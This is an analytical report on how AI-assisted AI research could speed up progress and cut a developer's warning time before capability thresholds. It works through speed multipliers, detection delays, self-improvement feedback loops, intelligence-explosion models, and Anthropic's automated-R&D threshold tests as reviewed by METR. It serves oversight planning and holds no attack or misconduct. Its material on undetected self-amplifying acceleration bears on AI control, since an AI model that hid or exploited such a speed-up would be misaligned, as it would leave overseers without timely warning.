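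Algorithms may supply somewhat more or less than half of progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. For the largest models, the estimates they cite of yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency range from 2.5-fold, for the early stage of training alone, to tenfold, for the whole process. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and growth is measured in logarithms, algorithms supply about 38 per cent of progress at the low figure and about 60 per cent at the high one. For a fourfold labour gain, m is then 1.22 or 1.36, a small difference compared with the others.

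The basic calculation assumes that algorithmic progress is proportional to research effort, which may also be wrong. Teams working at the same time can duplicate each other's results, and some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. If progress rose only with the square root of research effort, a fourfold labour gain would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.26 and give an m of 1.13, the same as a twofold gain in the basic calculation.

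The conversion requires the labour gain across all of a researcher's work, but many of the largest figures are for coding. If AI makes half of the work four times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the overall gain is 1.6 and m is only about 1.08. Anthropic has found that human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of the code.

The share of research that AI speeds up depends largely on whether it can judge what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, then asked its models to suggest the next step. A separate model, which could see how each session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. But in another 127 cases, where the human had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions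 beat the human's only about 20 per cent of the time.

The Redwood Research author likewise finds that AI has poor judgement in many areas and that its judgement is improving more slowly than its general ability. On this view, excellent performance on coding tasks whose results are easy to check would bring a moderate speed-up before something else held the company back. But the author also believes that much current progress comes from fairly unremarkable research. If so, fast engineers with ordinary judgement could speed it up considerably, and the overall gain would be larger than AI's poor judgement suggests.

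### What the estimates mean for lead time

If the detection delay d is six months and progress then returns to its old pace, the lost lead time, (m − 1)d, is about 0.8 months for an m of 1.13 and 1.8 months for an m of 1.3. If the faster pace continues, a threshold expected at month 24 arrives about 2.8 months early at the lower m and 5.5 months early at the higher. At these values, a developer that tests every six months would lose some of its warning but rarely all of it.

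The loss is proportional to m − 1, so someone who accepts a reported fourfold gain when the true gain is twofold overestimates m by only about 15 per cent but more than doubles the estimated loss.

A planner also has to estimate how much uplift the old rate already includes. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. Under the basic assumptions, the overall pace in March 2025 was already 1.05 times what it would have been without AI. The twofold gain in 2026 therefore makes m about 1.08 instead of 1.13 when measured against a trend from March 2025, and the lost lead time for a six-month delay falls from 0.8 months to about half a month.

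Uplift figures also go out of date quickly. A planner at Anthropic who still relied on the March poll in October would have expected a six-month delay to shorten lead time by 1.8 months. With METR's estimate of 1.9 for m, the reduction would be 5.4 months.

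## Judging whether the uplift compounds

The formulas for lost lead time hold m constant, but Anthropic's pace kept changing between March and October. A developer that makes faster progress gets better models sooner, and those models may speed up its research again. If they do, the pace keeps rising while nobody notices, and each extra month of delay removes more warning than the month before. If each gain is instead harder to repeat, the pace falls back and the formulas overstate the loss.

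### The feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues describe a feedback loop in algorithmic progress. More efficient algorithms give a developer a more capable model for the same training compute. That model adds to the developer's research effort, which leads to still more efficient algorithms. Diminishing returns weaken the loop, because each discovery leaves fewer easy ideas to find.

Each link in the loop has an elasticity, and multiplying three of them gives the loop strength:

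loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. It already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. The product is therefore the further percentage gain in efficiency that follows when a 1 per cent gain makes the AI researchers better. If the product is above one, each gain leads to a larger one, and progress keeps accelerating even if the developer never adds another researcher or chip. If it is below one, the gains shrink and the effect dies away.

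Automating all of AI research would not guarantee that the uplift compounds. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because a fully automated research department can still run out of easy ideas faster than it improves.

### Putting numbers into the loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency, staff numbers and the compute available for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.

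The estimate of how capability responds to efficiency comes from the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It relies on the assumption that better algorithms raise the score just as extra compute does. On that assumption, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, and a doubling adds about 4.5. If capability is the exponential of the ECI score, so that each extra point means the same proportional gain, the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency is 6.5.

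With a return of 1 and a response of 6.5, the loop strength reaches one when each additional ECI point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop strength to reach one, it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

There is almost no evidence on the remaining term, which is how much research effort rises per point. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That comes to about 9 per cent a point, or a loop strength of roughly 0.56. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

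The true figure may well be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is too high, and if labour makes up a third of research effort, as in the earlier conversion from uplift to m, even a true fourfold gain raises effort only 1.59-fold. This is about 3 per cent a point, and the loop strength drops to 0.19. (The conversion is this report's own arithmetic, as are the remaining calculations in this section unless a source is named for them.)

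An auditor can also use a developer's accounts to estimate the missing term, the response of research effort to capability. A more capable model can do the work of a larger number of weaker ones, and Cunningham and colleagues infer from older studies that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. The response is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. If the share were 10 per cent, effort would rise by 1.5 to 3 per cent a point, which implies a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2. For effort to rise by 15 per cent a point, the developer would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. The 15 to 30 per cent range combines two studies of different tasks and models, so an auditor should treat the result as a rough check on the survey figure.

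Other assumptions give a higher loop strength. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates of the return to software research, which include central values of 0.83 from computer chess and 1.89 from language models. With a return of 1.89, even a 9 per cent response per point gives a loop strength slightly above one.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose AI doubled the staff's output over the first 12 points of the index and doubled it again over the last four. Each of the last four points would then have added more than 17 per cent, which is above the line. Treating labour as a third of research effort would still bring the loop strength back down to about 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response is increasing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from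 GPT-1 to GPT-2.

In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, so 0.56 is too rough an estimate to treat as safely below one.

### A loop below one still speeds up progress

If the loop strength is 0.56, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.56 per cent through better AI researchers, then another 0.31 per cent, and so on. The gains add up to 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 per cent.

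The same factor applies to long-run growth. If training compute is fixed, the elasticities stay constant, and human staff and experimental compute keep growing at their old rates, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows

1/(1 − loop strength)

times as fast as it would without the feedback. At 0.56, efficiency that used to triple in a year would rise about twelvefold. The table gives the factor for several of the inputs above.

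| Rise in research effort per ECI point | Return to research | Loop strength | Long-run growth of algorithmic efficiency, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7% (fourfold labour gain counted in full) | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.9 times |
| 8.7% | 1 | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 8.7% | 1.89 | 1.06 | keeps accelerating |
| 2.9% (labour as a third of research effort) | 1 | 0.19 | 1.2 times |
| 2.9% | 1.89 | 0.35 | 1.5 times |

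These factors cover only algorithms, so they are not values of m. They also describe the rate that progress eventually reaches, and reaching that rate could take longer than the detection delay. But training compute is not fixed in practice. Its growth also makes models more capable, so they add still more to the research effort.

If the loop strength is below one, the acceleration can't sustain itself. But the old schedule may no longer work, because even a loop strength of 0.19 eventually makes algorithmic progress about a fifth faster.

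### Why later thresholds move most

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the same feedback with a delay. The model centers on a reproduction number. Burtsev calculates it by multiplying the gain in research productivity that a small rise in capability could bring by the fraction that survives testing, training and deployment, then dividing by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small lead grows from one development cycle to the next if the reproduction number is above one and shrinks if it is below one. If capability is measured as the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, the reproduction number equals the loop strength.

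Burtsev simulates the time to two thresholds, one for broadly competent AI and one for AI that performs far better. In every scenario, a capability gain takes half a year to affect research. The scenarios differ only in the strength of this feedback.

| Scenario | Years to first threshold | Years to second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24.00 | 96.00 |
| Weak feedback, reproduction number always below one | 21.35 | 74.13 |
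| Reproduction number slightly above one for a time | 12.90 | 24.73 |
| Stronger feedback | 8.40 | 11.08 |
| Strongest feedback | 4.50 | 4.95 |

Weak feedback brings the first threshold forward by 2.65 years (11 per cent) and the second by almost 22 years (23 per cent). The second moves further because the feedback has more time to build up. The size of the 22-year shift is also partly due to the assumed difficulty of research near the frontier. Without feedback, that difficulty makes the period between the two thresholds last 72 years, which leaves a lot of time for feedback to shorten.

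The dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match a survey in which experts' median date for human-level general AI was 2050, and nobody has directly measured the strength of the feedback, the fraction that survives or the rate at which research gets harder. The pattern is more useful than the numbers. Someone who finds a missed research capability and corrects only the date of the next threshold will probably still expect the later thresholds much too late.

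Self-amplification can also begin before anyone can detect it, because progress does not jump when the reproduction number passes one. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a half-year delay, a small lead grows by at most 20 per cent per cycle, or 44 per cent a year, however many researchers the developer adds. At the starting speed in Burtsev's scenarios, it would grow by less than 2 per cent a year, which no benchmark would reveal. In the scenario with a reproduction number slightly above one, self-amplification ends well before the first threshold, but that threshold still arrives 11 years early.

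Fast progress does not show that the loop is amplifying, because extra compute or staff can raise the pace without changing the reproduction number. Burtsev therefore recommends measuring how much each gain in AI's research ability adds to the next over several development cycles, instead of relying on the slope of benchmark scores.

A developer that measures only its own feedback loop could also miss amplification across the industry. Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and each gets another 0.5 from the other's published ideas, tools and departing staff. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, although neither would exceed one alone.

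### Lost lead time when the pace changes

To include compounding in the lost lead time, let the speed after the missed capability be

m × exp(kx),

where x is the progress made since the speed-up began, in years at the old rate. The new constant, k, describes how the speed changes as progress accumulates. If k is 0.25, each old-rate year of progress makes the pace 28 per cent faster. If it is −0.25, the pace falls by 22 per cent instead. At zero, the speed stays at m.

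Over a detection delay of d years, the developer makes −(1/k) ln(1 − kmd) years of old-rate progress. The plan already allowed for d of those years. If progress returns to the old rate on detection, the lost lead time is

−(1/k) ln(1 − kmd) − d,

which, for short delays, is approximately

(m − 1)d + k(md)²/2.

The first part is the loss at a constant speed. The second is the effect of compounding, which grows with the square of the delay. The table gives the loss in months for m = 2.

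| k | Delay of 3 months | Delay of 6 months | Delay of 9 months | Delay of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (pace fades) | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 0 (pace constant) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.25 (pace builds) | 3.4 | 7.8 | 13.6 | 21.3 |

At a constant pace, tripling the delay from three months to nine triples the loss. When k is 0.25, it quadruples the loss, from 3.4 months to 13.6.

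Over a short delay, an error in m can matter as much as compounding. With a six-month delay, raising k from 0 to 0.25 shortens the warning by another 1.8 months, and so does raising a constant m from 2 to 2.3. Because estimates of m are so uncertain, a planner who expects to notice the missed capability within three months can reasonably leave compounding out. With a one-year delay, the loss of warning is almost 14 months greater if the pace builds than if it fades.

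If nobody can slow the pace after detection, a threshold that was T years away arrives after (1 − exp(−kT))/(km) years. With m = 2 and k = 0.25, a threshold planned for month 24 arrives at month 9.4, and one planned for month 48 arrives at month 15.2. At a constant doubled pace, they would arrive at months 12 and 24. A developer who detects the speed-up at month 6 therefore has 3.4 months left before the nearer threshold, instead of 6.

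k cannot stay positive forever. With k at 0.25 and m at 2, the formula gives infinite progress after two years, so it is unreliable for delays approaching two years.

The sign of k is also not enough to tell whether the loop strength is above one. With a loop strength of 0.56, k can be positive for some time while the rate of progress rises towards its new long-run level, after which k falls to zero. With a loop strength above one, k stays positive until something in the loop weakens. If the developer stops adding staff and compute while the loop strength is below one, k turns negative.

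A developer could estimate k from two measurements of its speed. If progress ran at 1.5 times the old rate, and then at 1.9 times after as much further progress as the old rate would produce in a year, k would be ln(1.9/1.5), or about 0.24. This would require much more precise measurements than those now available. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's speed covers both 1.5 and 1.9, so a rise from one to the other could easily be noise.

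### What could make the gains fade

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) identifies three factors that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining bottlenecks limit progress. AI can keep improving on the first two while the bottlenecks remove most of the benefit.

Experimental compute is the most obvious bottleneck. The conversion to m included a harmonic case, in which labour is a poor substitute for compute. In that case, as AI labour becomes abundant, the effect of further capability gains on research effort falls towards zero, and so does the loop strength.

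*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the main attempt to measure how well labour replaces compute, reaches opposite results under different assumptions. In its baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so better AI could keep accelerating research without more machines. When the analysis accounts for the growing size of experiments on the largest models, they become strong complements, and extra labour achieves little without extra compute. The data on research compute and wages are limited, and the result depends on whether researchers can learn what matters from small experiments.

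In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) answer that algorithmic improvements also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same machines could run more experiments. They make a similar reply about training time, arguing that better algorithms could shorten successive training runs and so speed up the feedback loop.

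Both replies are plausible, but each has a limitation. Experiments that use less compute help only if their results still hold for the largest models. And a developer that uses an efficiency gain to finish a training run sooner can't also use it to make the model more capable, so it would have to choose between faster cycles and larger gains per cycle.

Some algorithms may also improve capability only with more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that efficiency in the early stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate this dependence with an extreme formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If training compute is 10, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10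 to 1,000 adds nothing, so AI researchers could discover excellent algorithms and still see no gain until they had more compute.

The past may make this problem look worse than it is. Developers expected to have much more compute each year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed supply of compute might look for different methods, as university groups with small budgets already do. No one knows whether such methods exist, and a developer with growing compute has less reason to search for them.

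AI could also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one to almost nothing and leaves the other unchanged, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with new model designs. If the spurt improves only the skills needed to optimise algorithms, models may not reach a biological capability threshold much sooner.

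### One jump or a lasting acceleration

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that can pick only the apples on the lower branches. Agents pick these quickly and cheaply, but people still have to pick the ones above. If h is human effort and a is agent effort, each adjusted for how fast the picker works, and λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, then the share left on the tree is

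λ exp(−h − a) + (1 − λ) exp(−h).

If agents can make 40 per cent of the possible research advances and people do nothing, the other 60 per cent remain however long the agents work. When people resume research, they make the same fraction of the remaining advances per unit of effort as before. The agents have produced a one-time gain in progress without making human research any faster.

This would change the calculation of lost lead time. Suppose that each new model brings a one-off gain worth a month of the developer's ordinary progress. If three models arrive during a six-month delay, the developer loses three months of warning. If no new model arrives in the following six months, it loses nothing more, whereas the loss calculated as (m − 1)d would keep growing.

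Some evidence fits this picture. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on training a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together cut the time needed to reach a set level of performance by about 11 per cent. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, a new training method called Muon, contributed by humans, cut the time by 21 per cent. Two contributions that Cunningham and Shetty attribute to AI systems saved only about 1 per cent each.

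Cunningham (2026) observes in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than people or to be unable to do it at all. Extra spending on agents therefore brings quick gains at first and then very little. Cunningham and colleagues report the same pattern from METR's tests on speeding up a small model's training, where agents made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run.

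That result also weakens another possible loop. If AI researchers reduce the compute needed to run models, the developer can run more AI researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this extra loop could make acceleration self-sustaining even when the main loop is too weak to do so alone. It won't do so if additional AI researchers run out of useful ideas almost immediately.

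METR (2026) warns that these tests measure only what agents achieve by themselves. People working with AI might do much better than either alone. Agents will also look weaker on a problem where other agents have already made the easy gains. A disappointing result on a popular test problem is therefore weak evidence about neglected parts of a company's code, where plenty of easy gains may remain.

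Cunningham and Shetty allow that a series of separate jumps may look like steady progress, because new models arrive often and a human discovery can open up new work for agents. They also leave out the help that AI gives human researchers. In their model, agents can start a self-sustaining acceleration if each generation improves the next by more than it was itself improved, which depends on how many simple improvements remain just beyond the current agents' reach.

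METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Several one-off gains in quick succession could explain this, and so could a lasting increase in research productivity. Someone could tell the two apart by checking whether progress slows between model releases, but that would take more than a few months of data.

### The case for a self-sustaining acceleration

Eth and Davidson begin with AI systems that can do every task in AI research. Soon after these exist, they argue, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. The pace of progress would jump, and it would keep rising if a given percentage increase in research effort improved software by a larger percentage.

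Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, using past progress in several areas of computing. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a system at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. They conclude that software has probably improved faster. If so, once AI does the research, doubling research effort would more than double software quality, which would supply enough extra effort to repeat the process. They think fully automated research could produce far more advanced systems within months, even without more chips.

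The argument for compounding is weak where it extrapolates from historical research to a vastly larger automated workforce. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how the conventional model infers a future explosion from past growth rates. Those rates come from teams that grew over years. If a company suddenly multiplied its researchers a thousandfold, many of them would duplicate each other's work or wait for the same result.

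Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, starts from the pace of automation instead of assuming that it is complete. In Tadepalli's model, an acceleration needs two kinds of progress, and the slower one sets the pace. AI must become able to perform a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will hold research back. It must also do more work per unit of compute, or the same chips will be spread over more tasks.

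Tadepalli measures the share of tasks automated using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. Excluding the part that comes from more training compute, progress in the share of tasks automated is 3.45 times as fast as the acceleration requires. Progress in work per unit of compute is only 1.07 times as fast as required, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

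Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations across the plausible inputs, and both kinds of progress were fast enough in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs come from noisy historical data. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which are two of the main reasons to expect the gains to fade. The result is compatible with the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether today's feedback is strong enough, while Tadepalli asks whether it would become strong enough if current trends continued.

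Compute shortages may ease if AI earns enough to pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic feedback alongside technological feedback. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this growth if automation advances quickly enough. But new data centres and chip factories take time to build, so the economic feedback is unlikely to add much during a detection delay of a few months.

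The METR note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues does not treat the evidence for any one bottleneck as overwhelming, and it does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. According to Tadepalli, better measurements of how fast AI's work per unit of compute is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs, more than everything else in the model combined. Until developers publish such measurements, a planner has no good reason to assume that k is zero or negative. If the planner assumes zero and k is really 0.25, a nine-month delay at double the old pace shortens the warning by four and a half months more than expected.

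## Estimating how long the faster progress goes unrecognised

The formulas for lost lead time use a speed multiplier and a detection delay, d. A planner can't observe d in advance but can estimate it by listing what has to happen between the start of the faster progress and the day the people responsible for safeguards recognise it. The list below and the calculations in this section are this report's own unless the text names a source.

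1. The next assessment comes due. If assessments are six months apart, a speed-up that begins at a random time waits three months on average and six at most.
2. The gain shows up in a model that testers can examine. A better training method raises no scores until the developer trains a model with it, and a training run can take three months or more.
3. The scores move far enough from the old trend that chance is an unlikely explanation.
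4. Someone works out whether AI caused the change.
5. The finding reaches the people who can strengthen safeguards or slow the work.

These parts can overlap. Evidence of a new trend builds up before the next assessment, and a developer can warn its board before it has determined the cause. Adding up all five parts therefore tends to overstate the delay. The exception is when an assessment happens slightly too early to be conclusive, so the question has to wait until the next one.

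### Separating a new trend from noise

Suppose a capability index used to rise by v points a year and now rises by mv. After t years, the best model scores (m − 1)vt points more than the old trend predicts. But scores also land above or below a trend by chance. If the typical error is s points, and the assessor wants a gap z times that large before believing it, the wait is

t = zs/((m − 1)v).

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has recently risen by about 15 points a year. With an illustrative error of 2 points and z = 2, the assessor needs a gap of 4 points to detect the faster progress. The table adds a fixed delay, f, of six months for everything else, and assumes that progress returns to its old pace once the assessor detects the change.

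| Speed multiplier (m) | Wait for a 4-point gap | Lead time lost during that wait | Lead time lost during the fixed delay | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 16 months | 3.2 months | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |
| 1.5 | 6.4 months | 3.2 months | 3 months | 6.2 months |
| 2 | 3.2 months | 3.2 months | 6 months | 9.2 months |

Waiting for a clear trend shortens the warning by 3.2 months, whatever the multiplier m. The assessor is convinced only once the developer is four points ahead of its old trend, and that lead equals 3.2 months of progress at the old rate. In symbols, the loss is (m − 1)t = zs/v, which doesn't depend on m. The fixed delay f shortens the warning by a further (m − 1)f, which grows with m.

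Halving the measurement error saves 1.6 months at any multiplier. Halving the fixed delay saves 0.6 months at a multiplier of 1.2 and three months at a multiplier of two. A developer should therefore improve its measurements if it is worried about a small speed-up, and its procedures if it is worried about a large one.

Lowering z to 1 would also save 1.6 months but cause more false alarms. If errors follow a normal distribution, a model on the old trend would set off the alarm about one time in six, instead of one in 44. That rate might be acceptable for ordering extra tests, but it is far too high for halting research.

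A small speed-up can stay hidden until it is too late to respond. With a threshold planned for month 24 and a multiplier of 1.2, the developer crosses it at month 20, two months before the 22-month recognition delay ends. The loss is four months rather than 4.4 because it can't exceed how much earlier the developer crosses the threshold. At a multiplier of two, the developer crosses at month 12 and the speed-up is recognised at month 9.2, leaving 2.8 months to respond.

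Fixed assessment dates can make the delay longer. Suppose the pace rises to 1.5 times its old level just after an assessment, and the next one is six months later. The gap is then 3.75 points, so the assessor reports no clear change. If the following assessment is another six months away, the delay is 12 months instead of 6.4, and the loss is six months instead of 3.2.

A gradual speed-up takes longer to notice. If the pace climbs steadily over a year from the old rate to twice that rate, the 4-point gap takes 8.8 months to open. The loss by then is again 3.2 months, but progress is running at 1.7 times the old rate, so any further delay adds to the loss quickly.

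The formula also assumes that the slope of the old trend is known exactly. If the slope could be wrong by 1.5 points a year, a multiplier of 1.2 never stands out at z = 2, because it adds only 3 points a year, which is no more than twice the uncertainty. At a multiplier of two, this uncertainty hardly changes the wait.

Anthropic's figures from spring 2026 show how hard individual models can be to interpret. A comment on the forum post *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* quotes the company's analysis of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic fitted a line to eight data points for its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, using its own variant of the index, and the line rose about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line. Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, was one point above it, which is within the margin of error.

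On a 4-point test, Mythos Preview shows a speed-up and Opus 4.7 doesn't, so someone who examined only Opus 4.7, the newest release, would have concluded that nothing had changed. Mythos Preview's 5.8-point gap above the trend line equals about five months of progress at the old rate. If the gap was real, Anthropic had already lost about five months of lead time compared with a plan based on that line. But one model far above the line could also be a one-off jump.

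### Choosing the old pace

Assessors who agree on the current pace can still disagree about the multiplier m, because they compare that pace with different stretches of the past. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives several doubling times for the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task models can handle. The horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole record since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. If 89 days is the current pace, m is 2.2 for someone who treats the whole record as normal, about 1.5 for someone who starts in 2023, and 1, meaning no speed-up, for someone who starts in 2024.

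The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, similarly shortened its estimated doubling time for cyber skills from 8 months to 4.7 months, a pace 1.7 times as fast. Newer models then exceeded that trend too (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026).

Nobody has shown that research automation caused either change. More training compute, or better methods that people devised, could also explain the changes. But a planner who had used the 8-month estimate to set dates needed to move those dates whatever the cause.

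The ECI looks steadier in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, and a later calculation using data from September 2024 onward gives 14. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. At the earlier rates, it would have risen 15 or 16 points over those 13 months, so the surplus is at most about two points. If the true rate had gone from 14 to 16 points a year, the score would take two years to get 4 points above the old trend. The steady ECI is therefore good evidence against a recent doubling across the industry, but it does little to rule out a small speed-up.

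It also looks steady only when compared with the period since 2024. Epoch AI found that the index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, so an assessor who used the earlier pace as the baseline would put m at about two.

METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same weakness. It compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the normal rate were a quarter higher than the one METR used, the estimated multiplier would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

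Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate also depends on other choices in the analysis, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and that it is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. For a six-month delay, the lost lead time is 2.4 months at 1.4 and 5.4 months at 1.9.

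A planner can limit this problem by writing down the baseline period before looking at new results and keeping it fixed. Otherwise each fast year becomes part of the baseline for the next, and the multiplier stays near one however quickly the models improve.

### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic sets out two ways to reach the automated research threshold in version 3.4 of its policy. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires all of the following:

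- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect.
- The new pace is also double the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant AI contributions to AI research. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, compute or general productivity, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

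The three generations apply to the past record, not to the new pace. Requiring the new pace to last for three generations could easily have added a year to the delay. The policy's wording also favours early recognition by letting Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed, and by requiring only a plausible link to automation, not proof.

The required size of the speed-up is more likely to cause delay. A steady multiplier of 1.9 never meets a requirement of two, yet it removes 10.8 months of lead time over a year. Anthropic can respond to a smaller speed-up, and the policy suggests that earlier or easier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible. But a planner shouldn't assume that faster progress began on the date Anthropic declares a doubling.

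Comparing with the fastest past rate sets an even higher threshold. Suppose Anthropic's usual pace was 13.6 points a year, but it managed 16 a year over one stretch of three generations. Progress would then have to reach 32 points a year to count, about 2.4 times the usual pace. The reason for this stricter test is that a company that has managed 16 points a year without much help from AI could do so again. However, the test would miss a real doubling of the usual pace.

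Attributing faster progress to a particular model can add further delay. A new model's score reflects research finished before that model could help, so any speedup it causes shows up only in the scores of later models. Anyone looking for evidence of that speedup therefore has to wait for at least one successor, even if the model's own score is far above trend.

Planners don't need to know why progress sped up before changing the dates when they expect to reach later thresholds. If models are improving twice as fast, the next threshold is closer whether the cause is AI, new staff or a good idea. The cause matters more for choosing a response, such as using less AI in research.

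### What Anthropic's assessments found

In early 2026, Anthropic used a different threshold, called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) said in a policy update on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

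Part of the difficulty was that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the models and no longer distinguished one from the next, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Five respondents initially gave answers that did not rule the threshold out. Anthropic followed up with them and concluded that they had misread the question or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, although one of the five never directly answered. The most cautious answer available was that the model had less than a 50 per cent chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months, which still leaves room for a great deal of risk.

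METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without a credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. This evidence is sensible but takes months to collect. METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI carried out all the experiments and engineering while people chose the direction.

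The later doubling test avoids that objection because it measures the pace of progress directly. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant overall progress.

The first notable result came with Mythos Preview in April, when Anthropic compared the slope of its index before and after a chosen date. The ratio between the slopes ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on that date, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card. Most of this range is above two. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI was not responsible, partly because it could confidently trace the gains to advances by human researchers and because the measurement is backward-looking.

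Those reasons concern what caused the acceleration rather than whether it happened, so a planner could have accepted them all and still moved the forecast dates for other capabilities. The width of the range was a better reason for caution, because a few new models are not enough to estimate the slope of a line very precisely.

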